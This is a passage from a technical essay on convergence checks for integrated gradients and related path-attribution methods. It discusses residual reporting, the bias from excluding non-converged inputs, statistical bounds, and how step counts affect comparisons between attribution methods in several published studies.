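One plot in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* compares each image's top-ranked paths through a small network with the ranking at 512 steps, but the number of images included changes with the step count. The plot omits 179 of the 1,012 images at 8 steps and 38 at 16 steps because every path contribution was exactly zero. No images are omitted at higher step counts, so the sample points at 8 and 16 steps probably missed the whole interval where the neuron under study was active for those images.

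These are the clearest failures in the set. If the plot included them, at most 82% of the images could have converged at 8 steps and at most 96% at 16.

### Why a low mean is not enough

Suppose 990 inputs have an absolute residual of 0.001 and 10 have a residual of 0.8. The mean is

(990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.8) / 1,000 ≈ 0.009

The mean error is below the tolerance of 0.01, even though ten of the 1,000 inputs have errors of 0.8, which is 80 times the tolerance. The median error of 0.001 doesn't show the problem either. Reporting the maximum error of 0.8 and the share of inputs that converged, 99%, makes it visible.

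Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026) report only a mean residual in *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*. They trained a small transformer to detect where fast solar wind runs into slower wind, and used integrated gradients to rank 11 measurements, such as proton density and magnetic field strength. With 128 steps, the mean residual was below 0.01 over 102 test events. If this is a mean of absolute values, the residuals add up to less than 1.02, so one event could have a residual of about 1 if the others were close to zero. If it is a mean of signed values, large positive and negative residuals could also cancel.

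A residual of 1 might still be harmless here, because the output is the sum of the logits over all timesteps labelled as part of the event. Such events last about 37 hours on average, or roughly 220 ten-minute timesteps. If each logit rose by 1 between the baseline and the input, the output would rise by about 220, and a residual of 1 would be less than 0.5% of that.

The calculation may therefore be very accurate. Mayank and colleagues describe the output and the baseline clearly, and they have published their code and trained models. But the article gives neither the output differences nor the largest residual, so a reader can't work out from the mean what share of the attributions converged without rerunning the analysis.

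### Plotting the share against the step count

An invented dataset of 1,000 photographs illustrates how different summaries behave as m grows. The relative residual is 1/m for 800 daylight photographs and 10/m for 170 night photographs. For the other 30, an endpoint mismatch keeps it at 30% regardless of m. The tolerance is 5%.

| Steps | Converged share | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
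|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 10.9% | 4% | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 80% | 5.9% | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| 100 | 80% | 3.4% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 200 | 97% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 5% | 30% |
| 400 | 97% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 30% |

The median error is within tolerance from the start. The mean error is within tolerance at 100 steps, although a fifth of the inputs still fail. The 99th percentile stays at 30% because more steps can't correct the mismatch.

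The share of inputs that have converged is flat between 25 and 100 steps, jumps at 200, and is flat again afterwards. Only the second plateau is permanent, but the two look the same on a plot. A plateau is therefore a reason to examine the remaining inputs, which may still converge with more steps.

Splitting the share by input type explains the jump. At 100 steps, all the daylight photographs have converged and none of the night photographs have. *GNN-VIEW* makes a similar split between its 50 random predictions and the 50 with the largest errors. The second group includes at most ten predictions from any one family of variables, because the largest errors were often for vertical wind speed at one high altitude.

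Combining results from such groups requires weighting each group by how common it is in the dataset. In the invented dataset, a sample of 100 daylight and 100 night photographs would have a converged share of 50% at 100 steps. With weighting, the share for these two types is 82%.

Box plots drawn without outliers can hide the worst inputs. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* plots its residuals this way. In such a plot, the example with 990 small residuals and ten large ones would appear as a single line at 0.001. A cumulative plot is safer because it shows the share of inputs within any given tolerance, so readers can apply their own.

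### An interval for the converged share

If the inputs are a random sample from a larger population, the share has a sampling error. The Wilson interval for a share p among n inputs is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 940 converged inputs out of 1,000, the centre is 0.938 and the half-width is 0.015, so the interval runs from about 92.4% to 95.3%. If the 1,000 inputs are the whole dataset, its converged share is exactly 94% and needs no interval.

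The Wilson interval also works when every input converges, where the simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives an interval of zero width. For 50 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. If 1% of inputs fail, a random pilot sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no failures. It takes about 300 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

In a large dataset, the class with the lowest share of converged images needs similar caution, because its share may be low by chance. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each. Even if every image had the same 94% chance of converging, the lowest share in any class would typically be only 80% to 82%. A low share is therefore better evidence of a real difference if it recurs in new images from the same class.

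### When evaluations are not independent

*Causal Integrated Gradients* plots the distribution of absolute residuals for both its causal method and ordinary integrated gradients, which gives much more detail than a mean. The plots cover 25,450 evaluations at 100 steps, for a model that predicts whether a blood cell was exposed to interferon-β, an immune signalling protein. The median absolute residual for the causal method is 0.0675, about 20 times that for ordinary integrated gradients.

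For ordinary integrated gradients, the largest residual is 211,000 times the smallest, but this ratio depends heavily on how close the smallest residual is to zero. The largest residual is about 0.02 if the smallest is 10⁻⁷, and about 2 if the smallest is 10⁻⁵. A 99th percentile and a maximum would be more useful. The residuals are also absolute, so without the matching output differences, we can't calculate the share of inputs that converged within a 5% tolerance.

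The 25,450 evaluations are not 25,450 different inputs. The test set has 5,090 cells, and the researchers explained them with models from five random seeds:

5 × 5,090 = 25,450

A cell that is hard to integrate in one trained model may well be hard in the others. If the five results for a cell have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the evaluations carry about as much information as 25,450/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones, or 8,483 for ρ = 0.5 and 5,090 for ρ = 1.

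The cells are also related, because they come from eight patients with lupus. Six of them account for all the training cells, so the test cells come from two patients at most. An interval based on 5,090 cells might be reasonable for other cells from the same patients, but it would be far too narrow for new patients, however many cells the dataset contains.

The same paper plots 14,076 evaluations for simulated gene data, also pooled across five seeds. In this case each seed produced its own dataset, so the total is the sum of five test sets of 2,514 to 3,000 cells each, and no cell appears five times. Because "pooled" can describe either design, a report should give the number of distinct inputs as well as the number of evaluations.

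For repeated evaluations, researchers can report a separate share for each trained model. They can also compute an interval by resampling whole groups, such as all the results for one cell, or all the cells from one patient if there are enough patients.

The same confusion can arise with multiple baselines. Achara and colleagues refined only five of their 128 reference paths, but all 128 belong to a single question, so the 96% that were not refined can't be taken as the share of questions that converged.

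### What the 2026 checklist asks for

The survey by Sarpong and Commey ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. Four items bear directly on convergence:

- R1 asks for the model and the exact output, such as a logit or a probability.
- R3 asks for the baseline or the distribution of baselines.
- R5 asks for the path and the number of steps.
- R7 asks for the approximation error budget and the number of steps or samples behind it. For sampling-based methods, it adds random seeds, variance estimates and convergence diagnostics "where feasible".

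The checklist has no items for the quadrature rule, the number format or the number of inputs that failed. It covers many attribution methods, so some gaps on numerical integration are understandable. Sarpong and Commey also offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

One worked example for integrated gradients uses a blurred baseline and 200 steps to explain an image classifier's logits. It gives an integration error below 1% on test images, relative to a run with 2,000 steps. That is a good reference run, but the example doesn't specify how many images it covers, how it measures the error, or whether the error was below 1% on average or for every image.

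The survey also describes the completeness check as trivial for methods that satisfy completeness as an axiom. This is true of exact attributions, but a finite sum can fail the check, so reporting residuals is still necessary.

### A model statement

This statement for an invented study includes the missing details:

> We explained the logit of the predicted class for 1,000 photographs sampled at random from a set of 50,000. We used a black baseline, a straight path, the midpoint rule and 32-bit arithmetic. We counted a photograph as converged if its absolute residual was at most 0.01 plus 5% of the absolute output difference, and if its attributions differed from those of a run with half as many steps by a relative distance of at most 0.05. At 256 steps, 940 photographs had converged (94.0%, 95% Wilson interval 92.4% to 95.3%), including 815 of the 830 daylight photographs and 125 of the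 170 night photographs. The ratio of the absolute residual to its tolerance had a median of 0.08, a 95th percentile of 1.2 and a 99th percentile of 6.5, with undefined values ranked as the largest. We reran the other 60 photographs with up to 4,096 steps, and 48 of them converged. The remaining twelve, nine of them night photographs, are unresolved. Seven have residuals that levelled off outside the tolerance, three were still changing at 4,096 steps, and two gave undefined values. We report our main results with and without these twelve. A supplementary file lists the residual, output difference and final step count for every photograph.

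## What happens when non-converged inputs are excluded

The easiest way to handle inputs that a study has marked as not converged is to leave them out and average the rest. The average then describes only the inputs that one procedure could integrate at one step count and tolerance. A claim about the whole dataset, such as "negation words receive 10% of the attribution", becomes a claim about that subset.

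### The size of the bias

Let p be the converged share. Let μ_C be the mean of some quantity over the converged inputs and μ_N its mean over the rest, both from accurate attributions. The mean over all inputs is

μ = p μ_C + (1 − p) μ_N

A study that drops the failures reports μ_C, so its bias is

μ_C − μ = (1 − p)(μ_C − μ_N)

A hypothetical study applies integrated gradients to a sentiment classifier on 1,000 film reviews. It measures the mean share of total absolute attribution that falls on negation words such as "not" and "never". The calculation converges for 800 reviews, where the mean share is 10%. For the other 200, the mean share would be 40% if the calculation converged. The mean over all the reviews would then be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, but the study excludes the 200 and reports 10%, a bias of 0.2 × (10 − 40) = −6 percentage points.

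A larger dataset doesn't help, because 100,000 reviews of the same kind would give a very narrow confidence interval around 10% that excludes 16%. Missing attributions are an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes such problems, which persist at any sample size, from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows.

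Exclusion can also make two models with the same mean appear to differ. If a second classifier also has a mean of 16% over all reviews but converges on every one, the study would report 16% for it and 10% for the first. Readers would wrongly conclude that the second model relies more on negation.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when people don't answer. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, give a formula, due to Bethlehem, in which the bias depends on the covariance between the measured quantity and the chance of responding. For integrated gradients with fixed settings, an input either converges or doesn't, and the formula becomes exact:

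μ_C − μ = Cov(c, y)/p

Here c is 1 for a converged input and 0 for any other, and y is the quantity of interest. Exclusion therefore causes no bias if every input converges, or if convergence is uncorrelated with y. The second condition is plausible when a crashed job loses a random batch of inputs. Exclusion also causes no bias if the study makes claims only about the converged inputs, though few readers care about that group in itself.

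If few inputs fail to converge, excluding them adds little bias to the mean of a quantity with a fixed range. A share lies between 0 and 1, so the bias in its mean can't exceed 1 − p, where p is the fraction of inputs that converge. When 99% converge, that limit is one percentage point. Signed attributions have no fixed range, so excluding even a few inputs with very large values can change their mean a lot.

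### Why failures are often related to the result

Steep transitions make convergence slow, and a steep transition may come from exactly the feature that decides the output. Take the function

F(x₁, x₂) = (1 − q)x₁ + q h(x₂)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Here x₂ stands for a negation word, x₁ for the rest of the text, and h is the steep sigmoid from the earlier examples. The exact attributions are 1 − q and q. With 25 steps, the right rule recovers only 33% of the rise in h, so the relative residual is 0.67q. A review passes a 5% tolerance only if q is below about 7.5%. In effect, the tolerance puts a cap on the quantity that the study wants to measure.

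Suppose q varies evenly between 0 and 40% across the reviews, so its true mean is 20%. The table shows what remains at 25 steps, and its last column gives the mean share the study would report.

| Tolerance | Reviews accepted | Exact mean share among them | Computed mean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 19% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 37% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 75% | 14.9% | 5.7% |

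The computed shares are even lower because the accepted reviews have errors too. When the residual is 5% of the total, one small attribution can still be off by 67%. At 100 steps, every review passes even the 2% tolerance, and the computed mean is 20%.

Real failures can cluster by type of input. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, traces wrong results from integrated gradients to spikes in the gradient. In some examples of two molecular patterns, a small change in one atom's values passes from atom to atom and reaches the output only when α is large. Narrow spikes are hard to integrate, so a convergence filter might well remove more molecules with these patterns than others. However, the benchmark studies unfaithful attributions, and the spikes may not have caused integration errors.

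A relative tolerance tends to exclude inputs whose output is close to the baseline's. If every review has an absolute residual of 0.02, a 5% tolerance accepts only those whose output differs from the baseline's by at least 0.4. Reviews that mix praise and criticism tend to have small output differences, so a study of how a model weighs conflicting evidence would lose many of the reviews it needs. A relative tolerance would also exclude many of the biological inputs in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, whose output differences are often near zero.

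An absolute tolerance also biases which cells are kept. The causal method relies on fitted models of how genes influence one another, and on real data the errors of these models may not vary smoothly along the path. These errors add to the residual, so filtering on it would tend to remove the cells that the models describe worst.

### Omitted images in a digit classifier

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* excludes some images from its overlap plot at low step counts. Its method divides an output change among the chains of neurons that lead from input to output. For each chain, it multiplies the derivatives from one neuron to the next and integrates the product along the straight line from baseline to input. Adding up these integrals for all the chains that start at a pixel gives that pixel's integrated gradient, so the numerical problem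 is the same as for integrated gradients.

The convergence test used a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. It followed one neuron in the first hidden layer that is often active on images of the digit 3 but has little net effect on the score for 3. The researchers found that this is because strong positive and negative contributions cancel. There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 chains from this neuron through the next two layers to the score. The test covered 1,012 images of a 3 and used a black image as the baseline.

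The residual was already below 1% of the output difference at 8 steps. At 64 steps, the overlap with the 512-step ranking exceeded 0.9 on the vast majority of images for the top 10, 100 and 1,000 chains. The researchers also compared each chain's contribution with its value at 512 steps, for the average over all images and for two single images. At 64 steps, the differences were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution.

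The omitted images, 179 at 8 steps and 38 at 16, could not be ranked because all their contributions were zero. At these two step counts, the overlap figures therefore cover only images where the neuron was active at one or more sample points.

The published counts also imply that the omitted images almost certainly all belong to the 451, out of 1,012, on which the neuron is inactive. On a straight path, the input to a first-layer neuron changes linearly with α, so the neuron can switch on or off at most once. At higher step counts, none of the images had all-zero contributions, including these 451, so the neuron must be active on the black baseline and switch off on the way to them. If it switches off before the first sample point, every contribution is zero. On the other 561 images, it stays active along the whole path.

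Excluding non-converged images changes the mix of images in the plot. At 8 steps, images that activate the neuron make up 561 of the 833 plotted, or 67%, compared with 55% of the full set of 1,012. If the omitted images were counted as having zero overlap, the median over the full set would fall at about the 39th percentile of the plotted images. The plot therefore overstates how well 8 steps work and understates the gain from adding more.

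The omissions at 8 and 16 steps are no reason to doubt the conclusion about 64 steps. The study lists no omissions at that step count, so the overlap above 0.9 refers to the full set of images.

The residual would have been a poor filter for these images. It compares the output change with the sum over all chains in the network, most of which don't pass through this neuron, so it could be below 1% at 8 steps even though every contribution through the neuron was wrongly zero.

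A second comparison in the study shows how excluding images can hide a result. At 64 steps, the researchers replaced the black baseline with a grey image, a white image and the average digit, and checked whether the chains kept their signs. They again excluded images with all-zero contributions, leaving 541, 526 and 560 images respectively. Most of these zeros are probably correct, because a neuron inactive at both ends of the path contributes nothing. But the neuron was active on 561 images, so at least 20 of the images excluded for the grey baseline and at least 35 of those excluded for the white one should have had nonzero contributions. The sample points apparently missed a short stretch just before the end of the path where the neuron was active.

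With the grey and average baselines, nearly all the chains changed sign on a few images where the neuron was only weakly active. With the white baseline, such images were missing because, according to the study, all their contributions were zero. Someone who saw only the white-baseline plot would conclude that the signs were stable on every image. Sampling more finely near the end of the path should bring the missing images back, but the study doesn't test this.

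### Evidence from simulation studies

No published study appears to have excluded non-converged inputs from an integrated-gradients analysis and tested whether the conclusions changed. The closest evidence comes from statistics, where researchers compare methods on thousands of simulated datasets and some methods fail to converge on some of them.

*Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies. Only 23% mentioned such problems, and 14% explained how they had handled them. The paper also reanalysed a comparison of seven methods for combining the results of many experiments, looking at how often each method finds an effect when none exists, which should happen 5% of the time.

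In one setting, two of the methods failed on 77% of the simulated datasets. Random-effects meta-analysis, a standard method, never failed, and its false-positive rate over all datasets was about 2%. Excluding every dataset on which any method had failed removed 79% of the datasets and raised that rate to about 7%, so the same method appeared too lenient instead of too cautious.

Selection caused this because the two failing methods need statistically significant results as input. The remaining datasets therefore had more significant results, even though the true effect was zero. The formula for the full mean implies that the false-positive rate in the discarded datasets was below 1%.

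Such errors can persist for a long time. Pawel and colleagues give the example of a rule of thumb for choosing sample sizes in logistic regression, which comes from a 1996 paper with more than 8,000 citations. Later research found that the results of the simulation supporting the rule depended on how the researchers had handled runs that didn't converge.

These examples show that exclusion can reverse a conclusion, but not how often it does so for integrated gradients, where failure rates and their causes may be very different.

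### Refining the failures

The best remedy is to compute the missing values. Pawel and colleagues distinguish failures where a true value exists but was not observed, such as a run that hits a time limit, from failures where no true value exists. An integral that needs more steps is the first kind. Achara and colleagues kept all 128 reference prompts in their average by adding points to the five difficult integrals, and *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* used twice as many steps for its slowest-converging model as for the others. If an endpoint mismatch caused the failure, the remedy is to correct the code.

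Suppose that 150 of the 200 failed reviews converge after refinement and that the mean share for those 150 is 38%. The mean over all 950 converged reviews is then 14.4%, which is much closer to 16% than the original 10% was.

The last 50 reviews, which have a mean of 46% in the example, do not necessarily resemble the 150 that converged late. Similarly, NCES, the US agency for education statistics, warns in a guideline that people who never respond to a survey may not resemble those who respond only after many attempts.

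If refining every failure takes too much compute, refining a random sample of them is more informative than refining the easiest ones. Suppose a study refines 50 of the 200 failures, chosen at random, with as many steps as they need. If the shares among the failures have a standard deviation of 25 points, the sample mean has a standard error of about 3 points. Because the failures are only a fifth of the dataset, this adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the full mean. The estimate is trustworthy only if nearly all the sampled reviews converge. Similarly, NCES considers a follow-up survey less useful for modelling bias if its own response rate is below 70%.

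### Comparing the two groups

Many traits of an input are available without any attributions, such as its length, its class, the model's confidence and the output difference. Comparing these traits between the converged and failed inputs can reveal selection. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 reviews contain a negation word:

| | Converged | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a negation word | 240 | 160 |
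| Reviews without one | 560 | 40 |
| Share with a negation word | 30% | 80% |

The difference between 30% and 80% is a clear sign that the failures matter for a claim about negation. When there are many traits to check, a regression or decision tree that predicts failure can identify the important ones. Pawel and colleagues recommend such models but found none in the studies they reviewed.

Similar traits among excluded and retained inputs are only weak reassurance, because two reviews of the same length and class can still have very different attributions. A stronger check is to test whether explanations behave alike in different groups. Deletion tests measure how much a prediction changes as important inputs are removed. *GNN-VIEW* ran them separately for random predictions and for those with the largest errors.

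### Bounds on the full mean

When some inputs stay unresolved, a study can report every value that the full mean could take. If the quantity must lie between L and U, then

p μ_C + (1 − p)L ≤ μ ≤ p μ_C + (1 − p)U

For the 200 failed reviews, L is 0% and U is 100%, so the full mean lies between 8% and 28%. This interval is 20 points wide because 20% of the reviews failed. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for ratings on a fixed scale and proves that no narrower bounds follow from the observed data alone. After 150 reviews are refined, the interval in the example becomes 13.7% to 18.7%, which excludes the original 10%.

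Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran considered them for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them for this reason. The textbook adds that they don't work for quantities without a fixed range, which rules out most signed attributions. A study can instead bound a share, a rank or the fraction of inputs whose top feature is a negation word.

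Further knowledge narrows the interval. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption contributes, as in this table for the original 200 failures:

| What the study knows or assumes about the failures | Full mean |
|---|---|
| Shares lie between 0% and 100% | 8% to 28% |
| Also, the 40 reviews without negation words have a share of 0% | 8% to 24% |
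| Also, their overall mean is at least that of the converged reviews | 10% to 24% |
| Also, their overall mean is at most 50% | 10% to 18% |
| Their mean equals that of the converged reviews | 10% |

The second row needs no assumption, because a word that doesn't occur can't receive attribution. Dropping the failures and presenting the result as a claim about all reviews means assuming the last row.

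A related calculation finds the failures' mean at which a conclusion no longer holds. Suppose the study claims that negation words receive less than 15% of the attribution. The mean over all inputs is 8% plus a fifth of the failures' mean, so the claim is false if the failures' mean is 35% or more. Readers can judge whether 35% is plausible, and refining a few of the failures may be enough to settle the question.

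### Varying the tolerance

Repeating the analysis at several tolerances takes almost no extra computation, since the residuals and attributions already exist. If the mean changes steadily as the tolerance loosens, convergence is probably related to the result. In the steep sigmoid example, the computed mean rose from 0.5% to 5.7% as the tolerance increased from 2% to 20%.

When loosening the tolerance changes the mean, part of the change can come from the larger errors of the newly accepted inputs, and not only from which inputs are included. Tightening the tolerance while recomputing the attributions with more steps helps separate the two causes. A stable mean is reassuring only about inputs that enter or leave as the tolerance changes, not about those with undefined or very large residuals, which are always excluded.

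### Reweighting

Reweighting lets converged inputs stand in for similar inputs that failed. In the example, 560 of the 600 reviews without a negation word converged, and each gets a weight of 600/560. Of the 400 reviews with one, 240 converged, so each gets a weight of 400/240. The mean share is 0% in the first group and 33.3% among the converged reviews in the second. The reweighted mean is therefore

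0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 33.3% = 13.3%

This removes just over half of the bias. The rest remains because the failures among reviews with a negation word have a mean share of 50% instead of 33.3%.

Reweighting would be unbiased only if, within each group, convergence were unrelated to the attribution. Sverchkov, in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, notes that most adjustments for missing survey answers make a similar assumption, and that it often fails. The assumption is doubtful for integrated gradients because, if decisive words cause steep transitions, the reviews that depend most on negation will fail to converge most often, even within their own group. A study that reweights should therefore name the groups, state the assumption and report the unweighted mean and the bounds alongside the reweighted result.

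## Comparing attribution methods whose errors differ

Studies that rank attribution methods usually run each one at a fixed setting and score the results. If one method has converged and another hasn't, the scores reflect numerical error as well as the methods themselves.

The scores can also measure quite different things:

- **Accurate integration** means that the computed attributions are close to the exact integral. Residuals and reference runs test this.
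- **Faithfulness to the model** means that highly ranked features are the ones the output depends on. Researchers test it by deleting features, or with networks whose decision rule they know.
- **Agreement with human expectations** means that a person would have picked the same features. For photographs, a common test is whether the highlighted pixels lie on the labelled object.

If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the water, which is not what most people expect. Computing the integral accurately doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is faithful or that it matches people's expectations.

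### Setting up the comparison

The methods should explain the same output for the same inputs, and share a baseline if both use one. If one method has no baseline, the comparison needs a test that applies to both, such as deleting the features each ranks highest.

Results are worth reporting both at equal compute and at adequate convergence. At equal compute, every method gets the same computing time or number of gradient evaluations, including any pilot runs, which shows users with limited compute which method to choose. At adequate convergence, every method gets as many steps as its own stopping rule requires, so the results compare the attributions that the methods define. The ranking of methods can change between 20 steps and 2,000. Methods such as IDGI have zero residual at any step count, so their convergence can only be checked by comparing runs.

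Some calculations may still fail to converge at the largest step count, and averaging each method over only the images on which it converged is then misleading. Suppose method A scores 60 on each of 800 easy images and 40 on each of 200 hard ones, while method B scores 58 and 38. A is two points better on every image. If A converges on all 1,000 images and B only on the easy ones, A's average is 56 and B's is 58, so B appears better.

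On the 800 images where both converged, A leads 60 to 58. The study should report this comparison along with the number of images on which only A, only B or neither converged. Leaving out the hard images can still bias any claim about the whole dataset. Since both methods explain the same images, a confidence interval should use the per-image differences.

### A finding that depends on the step count

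In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied whether a language model's internal computation can be used to tell if the model describes its own decisions accurately. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products for fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes such as price and noise. The training data contained only choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

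Early in training, the model chose well but described its preferences poorly. The correlation between the preferences it reported and those implied by its choices was 0.25, compared with 0.83 later in training. The researchers then built 32 pairs of models by adding an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to the early and late versions. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the late version reported their preferences accurately.

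Atkinson and colleagues used a path integral to measure how much each part of an adapter contributed to the decisions and to the self-reports. The path scales the adapter's outputs from zero to full strength. The attributed quantity is the KL divergence between the scaled model's predictions and the full model's. The researchers averaged the attributions over 50 prompts for each task, then computed the cosine similarity between the two tasks' averages. A high similarity means the same parts of the adapter contribute most to both.

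With seven steps of the midpoint rule, the mean similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a gap of 0.26. The table shows how the gap depends on the step count.

| Steps | Gap in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
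| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

With one step, the interval includes zero, so the study would have found no clear difference between the two groups. The gap triples between three and four steps, then shrinks a little with each further step.

Atkinson and colleagues say that the estimate stabilises by four steps. The gap does seem to persist from there on, but its size is less certain because it was still shrinking when the test stopped at seven steps. The intervals don't cover this uncertainty because they come from resampling the 32 pairs. They describe how the gap would vary with other adapters, whereas integration error can shift the results for all pairs in the same direction.

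The paper reports no completeness residual, although calculating one would take little compute. The divergence is zero at full strength, so the attributions for a prompt should add up to minus the divergence with the adapter switched off. Recomputing the similarities with 14 and 28 steps would test this finding more directly.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the integral also supports the conclusion. The researchers switched on only some of an adapter's weight matrices and measured how much of its effect returned. When they chose the matrices using attributions from one task and tested them on the other, accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices for the same recovery. Accurate reporters also recovered more when the researchers chose the matrices at random, which involves no attributions.

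### The LibraGrad benchmark

In 2024, Mehri and colleagues compared integrated gradients with 13 other attribution methods on vision transformers. They proposed LibraGrad, which changes a transformer's gradients without changing its output, for instance by treating the attention weights as constants. Users can combine it with most gradient-based methods.

The main test deleted image patches from most to least important and tracked how often the network kept its original prediction. The score is 100 minus the area under the resulting curve, so a higher score means the predictions changed sooner. In the table, FullGrad+ sums gradient times input over every layer and includes terms for the network's biases.

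| Method | Layers used | ViT-B, four datasets | Seven other transformers, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 26.9 | 25.4 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Input | 36.6 | 32.1 |
| Gradient times input | Input | 37.0 | 30.7 |
| Gradient times input with LibraGrad | Input | 38.1 | 45.1 |
| FullGrad+ | All | 48.1 | 40.6 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | All | 62.8 | 64.2 |

On ViT-B, integrated gradients scored 26.2 points below FullGrad+ with LibraGrad and needed about 50 times as many gradients. Differences in completeness error may explain the lower score. On the seven other networks, the average error was 6.2 for integrated gradients and 0.0 for a LibraGrad method.

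FullGrad with LibraGrad has zero error, but FullGrad+ did best on the deletion test. FullGrad uses gradient times input once and credits the rest of the output to biases. FullGrad+ repeats the calculation at every layer and adds up the results, which counts much of the output several times. It therefore isn't complete, meaning that its attributions don't generally add up to the output, with or without LibraGrad.

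Across the seven networks, larger integration errors also did not go with larger gaps in deletion scores (the correlation is about −0.6). The gap was 36.8 points on FlexiViT-L, which had the smallest error, and 26.5 on ViT-L, which had the largest. This is weak evidence, because there are only seven networks and their outputs may differ in scale.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of layers. On ViT-L, ordinary integrated gradients scored 35.9 and FullGrad+ with LibraGrad scored 62.4. Mehri and colleagues also applied path integration to FullGrad+, and that combination scored 42.1. Using all layers therefore accounts for about 6 of the 26.5 points. The other 20 or so come from LibraGrad's altered gradients and any integration error, and only a run at several step counts could separate the two.

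The choice of label also affected the comparison. In the deletion test on ViT-L, path integration raised the score of FullGrad+ from 49.1 to 52.5 when the test tracked the correct label, but lowered it from 45.1 to 42.1 when the test tracked the predicted label.

Mehri and colleagues separately measured agreement with human expectations by checking whether highly ranked patches lay on the labelled object. Integrated gradients averaged 43.3, not far above the 38.3 of a random order, while FullGrad+ with LibraGrad averaged 67.9. The same method came first on both this object test and the deletion test for only one of the seven networks. On FlexiViT-L, for example, HiResCAM with LibraGrad located objects best, scoring 81.6 against 75.1 for FullGrad+ with LibraGrad, but it scored lower on deletion, at 56.5 against 59.1.

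### Do path integrals fail for language models?

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that integrated gradients perform poorly for large language models. The paper's three methods score each token by the size of a single gradient. Depending on the method, that gradient describes the score of one target word, the model's confidence, or the direction that most changes its whole set of predicted probabilities.

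They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of an English story passage and the last word of a translation from German. For 1,000 passages per task, they replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A more negative score is better.

Integrated gradients used a baseline of zeros and 20 steps of the right rule. The benchmark also included gradient times input, which is equivalent to integrated gradients with the same baseline and rule but only one step. The table gives results for four of the twelve combinations of model and task.

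| Model and task | 1 step | 20 steps | Best of the three new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.55 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | −1.12 | −0.69 | −1.17 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | −1.56 | −0.69 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.17 | −1.34 | −1.20 |

On the two Qwen models, going from 1 to 20 steps changed the score by at most 0.01 on either task. On Gemma-3 1B, the same increase lost more than half of the effect on stories. On Gemma-3 4B, the 20-step version beat every other method on translation, leading the best new method by 0.145 (95% interval 0.112 to 0.178). This was its only win, but "poorly for LLMs" is too broad a description of these mixed results.

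Liu and colleagues report neither residuals nor scores at other step counts, so their results don't show whether 20 steps were enough. Wang and Atanasova chose at least 500 steps for somewhat larger models, though with a different baseline.

More steps could make the scores worse. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the beginning of the path, where all token embeddings are close to zero. They found large gradients concentrated on the earliest tokens around α = 0.01. They attribute this to attention sinks, a known pattern in which attention layers put heavy weight on the first tokens regardless of their meaning.

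The benchmark's first sample point is at α = 0.05, so its sum skips the region around 0.01. If the gradients there are as large as the researchers report, the exact integral may give the first tokens even more credit than the 20-step sum does. The zero baseline would then be at fault, and more accurate integration would only make the problem more visible.

The ranking of methods also depends on how the test removes a token. Liu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with padding embeddings in place of zeros. On Gemma-3 1B's stories, all five methods then scored −0.80 or −0.81, so the 20-step version was no longer behind. It also lost its lead on Gemma-3 4B's translations. On LLaMA-3.2 3B's stories, the 20-step version stayed behind, at −0.77 against −1.32 for a single step. Repeating the benchmark with 200 and 2,000 steps and a second baseline would show how much of the remaining deficit comes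 from integration error.

### Integrated gradients in circuit discovery

Researchers look inside language models for circuits, small sets of connections that carry out a particular task. The direct way to test a connection is activation patching, which means running the model on a sentence, replacing the connection's value with its value from a slightly altered sentence, and measuring the change in the output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, so testing them one at a time is slow.

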